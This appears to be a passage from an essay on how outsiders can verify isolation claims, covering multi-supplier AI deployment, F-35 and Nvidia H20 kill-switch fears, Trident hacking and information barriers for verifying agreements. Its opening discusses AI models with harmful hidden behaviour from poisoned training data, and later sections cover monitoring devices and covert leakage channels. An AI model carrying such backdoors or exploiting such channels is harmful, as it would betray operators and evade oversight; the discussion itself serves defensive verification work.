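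Using several suppliers makes a network more likely to always have a working model, but also more likely to contain a harmful one. This is a disadvantage if a single bad model could leak or corrupt something important. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 1% chance of delivering a model with harmful hidden behaviour. Compared with using one supplier, the chance that every model is bad falls from 1% to one in a million (0.01³), while the chance that at least one is bad rises from 1% to about 3% (1 − 0.99³).

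The suppliers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. They train their models on much of the same public text and may use the same serving software, so one poisoned document or one software flaw could affect them all. A site can get more of the benefit by giving important questions to two models and having a person look into any disagreement. It should also practise switching from one model to another while both suppliers are still cooperating.

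## Can an ally, a customer or a rival state check an isolation claim?

When the Pentagon stopped trusting Anthropic, it could audit the machines that ran Claude. Most outsiders who care whether a military system is isolated cannot inspect its machines. They include allies who fly the same aircraft, customers who buy chips from a rival's supplier, and rival states checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement.

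The evidence that would convince these outsiders would also help them attack the system. A complete cabling plan shows whether a network has an outside connection, but also where one could be added. A list of installed updates shows which flaws remain unfixed. Hosts therefore tend to release only summaries or evidence they have picked themselves, which offers little reassurance, as with the 18 memory chips that L-3's supplier chose for testing. The EastWest Institute describes the same tension in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors need confidence and the host country needs to protect classified information.

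### Allies and the F-35

In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European news outlets began to discuss whether the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold abroad. Foreign officials denied this at the time, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, says on its website that the story came from an unsubstantiated rumour on social media (*There Is No Kill Switch*).

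There is no public evidence of a kill switch, but officials' denial that one exists adds little further evidence against it. Suppose an ally puts the chance of a kill switch at 5%, and thinks officials would be certain to deny it if it didn't exist and 95% likely to deny it if it did. The denial lowers the ally's estimate only to about 4.8%.

Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, argue that Washington could quickly degrade a foreign F-35 fleet, and soon ground it, without a kill switch. The jet's computers use mission data files to recognise threats such as enemy radars, and US facilities update these files (Armed Forces Press, 2025). Spare parts come from a shared pool that the American programme office manages. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) adds that the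 core source code remains under US control. The outlet has an interest in discouraging the sales, but American officials have long refused to share that code.

An ally might not recognise deliberate pressure. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports government auditors' finding that the share of F-35s ready for all their assigned missions had fallen to 25% in fiscal 2025. With readiness that poor, a foreign air force waiting months for a part could not easily tell whether Washington was withholding it.

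The ally can test some of this dependence by disconnecting a squadron from the American logistics network for a month and seeing what stops working. The test would not reveal a dormant command hidden in the software. To find one, the ally would need the source code, a way to check that the installed program matches it, and enough time to review the code.

Partners can also use their leverage as buyers. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, used Defense Department documents to show that two countries had threatened to leave over problems with the jet. Foreign operators had long complained that the F-35's logistics system sent data about their aircraft back to the United States.

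European worries had spread beyond the F-35 by 2026. *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes countries hurrying to build their own satellites after the United States restricted access to satellite data during recent crises. In October, Ukrainian forces said their Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working properly above about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes Starshield, as saying that the US military and ultimately the president decide any such limits. Reports differed on who had ordered this limit.

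Starshield is a live service, so its supplier can always change it, whereas an F-35 in flight can keep flying without its supplier's permission. But the Ukrainian case probably explains why denials do so little to calm buyers. Margaret Kosal, a former Defense Department official, said in OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025) that the unease over the jet signalled "a lack of confidence in the U.S." Technical inspectors could find out what Washington is able to do to an ally's aircraft, but they could not determine what it will choose to do.

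### China's questions about Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World (2025). The regulator published no test results. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes, but this one required Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting material.

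The regulator may also have had commercial motives. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Nvidia answered within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993 and in which researchers found serious flaws. These are good arguments against building a back door, but not evidence that the H20 lacks one. Better evidence would include the chip's design files, but those are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets and would show an attacker where to look for weaknesses.

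China's suspicion had a basis in American politics. In May 2025 members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to stop smuggling to China. The draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this."

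Foster's account is second-hand, and being able to add a tracking feature does not mean Nvidia has hidden one. In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A feature that the customer turns on is not a back door, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably ask whether anyone else could turn it on.

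Remote location checks also conflict with isolation. A verifier can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing its signed reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip behind an air gap cannot reply, so the verifier could not distinguish it from a smuggled chip that had been unplugged. An isolated site would need inspections or attestations instead.

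A Chinese military laboratory can do some checks without Nvidia's help. It could run H20s on a closed test network for months and record all their outgoing traffic. That should catch a chip that regularly reports its location, but not one that stays silent until it receives a secret command. An air gap would block a command sent over the internet, whether or not Nvidia is telling the truth, but it would not stop a fault timed to appear on a certain date.

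### The public and Britain's Trident submarines

Britain keeps at least one of its four nuclear-armed submarines at sea at all times, and ministers have cited their isolation as a reason to trust them. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, said in a 2016 Ministry of Defence speech, *The case for the retention of the UK's independent nuclear deterrent*, that "while deployed, submarines operate in isolation" and that it was hard to think of a system less susceptible to cyber-attack.

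In *Hacking UK Trident*, a report for the London think tank BASIC, Abaimov and Ingram (2017) called the claim that isolation made Trident safe from hacking "patently false, and complacent". They agreed that submarines on patrol are air-gapped, except when they receive very simple data by radio. But they objected that hostile code could enter earlier, during construction, maintenance or a software update, and wait for an event such as an order to launch. They estimated that each submarine spends only 30% to 45% of its time at sea, so isolation on patrol covers less than half of its working life.

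The Independent reported that the ministry maintained nobody could hack the submarines at sea because they had no internet connection. That addresses remote hacking but not the main threat BASIC had described. BASIC's case is also limited because Abaimov and Ingram used only public information, their attack scenarios are fictional, and they did not identify any actual infection. They also count networks that send encrypted data over untrusted lines as air-gapped, so their agreement with the ministry about the air gap is weaker evidence of isolation than it seems.

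Outsiders cannot settle the argument. Fallon told the BBC in 2017 that the government never comments on the systems its submarines use, according to The Independent. In 2015, a junior submariner claimed that crew members often boarded without having their bags checked. Ministers replied that most of the sailor's allegations were wrong or based on misunderstandings, and the public could not check either account.

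A later story shows how easily the public can also overestimate a problem. In August 2024 The Telegraph reported that developers in Belarus, and one working from Russia, had written part of the software used by British nuclear submarine engineers, according to the Kyiv Independent. The software was the staff intranet of Rolls-Royce Submarines, which makes the submarines' reactors, but some people thought it ran the submarines. Employees used the intranet for business news, wellbeing support and collaboration, and it held their personal details and an organisation chart, the Kyiv Post reported.

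The contractor, WM Reply, was supposed to use British staff with security clearance. Before the work began, its employees discussed hiding the developers' origin, for example by having one engineer in Britain compile the code or by using the names of dead British people. The defence ministry's inquiry found that WM Reply had not made clear to Rolls-Royce that the developers were in Belarus and Siberia. WM Reply said it had not endangered national security. Rolls-Royce said it checked all the code before putting it on its network, and that nobody without clearance could reach sensitive data through the intranet.

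In *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Maria Eagle (2024) said that the intranet was separate from Rolls-Royce's classified systems and that investigators had found no evidence that Belarusians had gained access to sensitive information. She did not say what kept the systems apart. Even if the classified network was perfectly isolated, a list of the people who work on submarine reactors could help a spy decide whom to approach.

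In the House of Lords that October, Des Browne, a former defence secretary, asked where the public could find a "credible, comprehensive rebuttal" of the story. Parallel Parliament's *Public Procurement* (2024) records that the minister pointed to the investigation by the ministry and Rolls-Royce, the two organisations whose security was in question.

A government can make an isolation claim more credible by letting an independent body with security clearance examine the evidence and publish its judgment, as Britain did with the Huawei evaluation centre. The public still has to trust that body, but no longer has to rely on the people who run the system. A court provides weaker assurance if the judge sees sworn statements but not the machines, as in the Claude dispute.

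### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control experts have worked on a harder version of this problem, in which the two sides may be enemies. Suppose a country promises to dismantle a warhead and shows inspectors a sealed container. Measuring the container's radiation could confirm that it holds a weapon, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. Revealing them could also breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the host from helping other countries build such weapons.

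An information barrier sits between the radiation detector and the inspectors. It compares the measurement with criteria both sides agreed in advance and shows only a pass or a fail, according to a UK government account of its research. Britain and Norway began developing one in 2007 through the UK-Norway Initiative. They wanted it to be robust, simple and fairly cheap (Mykkeltveit, 2012). In 2009 each country built a prototype from a jointly agreed design, and they completed a second system the next year (UK government, 2012).

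Both sides have to trust the same instrument, so neither can simply bring its own. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time, and the host worries that the inspectors have rigged it to record secrets. Chambers (2020) lists trust in equipment among the key challenges for the British programme.

Random selection can help inspectors guard against rigged instruments. Suppose the host supplies ten instruments that should be identical, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and five others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged only one, it has a 10% chance of being the one in use. Rigging more makes it more likely that the inspectors will dismantle a rigged one. With three rigged, the host's chance of having one in use and escaping detection falls to 5% (0.3 × 1/6). This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged instrument, which is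 much easier with a simple circuit than with a modern processor.

Even a well-designed procedure can lose people's trust. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain ran a practice dismantlement in which participants played hosts and inspectors. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted".

### Information barriers for computers

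An information barrier could check some narrow facts about a computer. For example, a jointly built device could compute the hash of the model weights on a server and show only whether it matches an agreed value. Inspectors could then confirm that the weights were the declared ones without seeing them. They would still have to be sure that the server was running that copy and not another one on a hidden disk.

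Isolation is much harder to check this way, because an isolation claim covers a whole building and everything people do in it, while the warhead test checks one object for a physical property. Technicians can also connect a network cable after the inspectors leave.

Research on verifying international AI agreements offers some useful tools, although it has a different aim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how states could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are training a large model, and whether model evaluation results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks that rely on features inside chips, separate monitoring equipment and people. The monitoring equipment includes network taps, which copy or measure the traffic on a cable, and sensors for physical quantities such as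 power use.

A network tap is the most relevant of these to isolation. If both sides trusted the taps on every declared cable leaving a building, the taps could confirm that only an agreed kind of traffic had crossed them. They would not reveal an undeclared cable. A power sensor would reveal little, because sending a stolen file takes hardly any electricity compared with running a model.

The monitoring equipment could break the isolation it is meant to check, since it would sit inside a secret building and report to a rival. One solution is to have it show a single pass or fail result each day, at a fixed time, on a light that an inspector reads. That would leak at most one bit a day, so a 256-bit encryption key would take more than eight months to leak. The host would still need to check that the device contained no hidden radio.

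Features built into the chips look less promising between rivals. The host controls the building, so it could open the servers and try to extract the keys that sign attestations, as researchers did in 2025. The cryptographic proofs that Anthropic described in 2026 avoid this weakness, but they do not test whether a system is isolated.

People may be the best source of evidence about hidden connections. A contractor complained about Microsoft's digital escorts a year before the public heard of them, and a whistleblower exposed the Belarusian developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes for similar reasons. A rival would most want such programmes in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners, but they would probably work badly there.

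### Which of the six claims an outsider can test

Whether an outsider can check an isolation claim depends mostly on how close it can get to the equipment. A customer often has the equipment in its own building. Foreign inspectors might visit under managed access, in which the host plans what they can see and covers or removes the rest.

| Claim | Customer with the equipment | Foreign inspector on a managed visit | Someone outside the fence |
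|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No outside network path | Can trace cables and record traffic | Can check the cables the host shows | Might find a connection, but cannot rule one out |
| 2. Controlled removable media | Can control its own staff | Can read records and watch one day's work | Cannot test |
| 3. No usable emissions | Can measure them | Can measure them if the host allows a receiver | Can listen for them |
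| 4. Untampered hardware | Can X-ray it, but not see inside most chips | Could dismantle spare units chosen at random | Cannot test |
| 5. Clean software and data | Can check signatures and test behaviour | Could compare hashes with an agreed list | Cannot test |
| 6. No supplier access | Can cut the supplier's link and see what fails | Mostly has to believe the host | Depends on leaks and court records |

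Customers can test the most, and an ally that buys a weapon should negotiate for those tests before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. Inspectors from a rival state could get reasonable evidence on the third claim and on narrow parts of the first, fourth and fifth. They could learn little about the second, because staff could follow the rules on removable drives during an inspection and break them at other times.

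Emissions are the only item on the list that an outsider can properly test without permission, because the claim is that an eavesdropper at the fence can't pick up a readable signal. A rival that did pick one up would have every reason to keep quiet, so the host learns nothing from a rival's silence. An ally with good receivers could run the same test and report what it finds.
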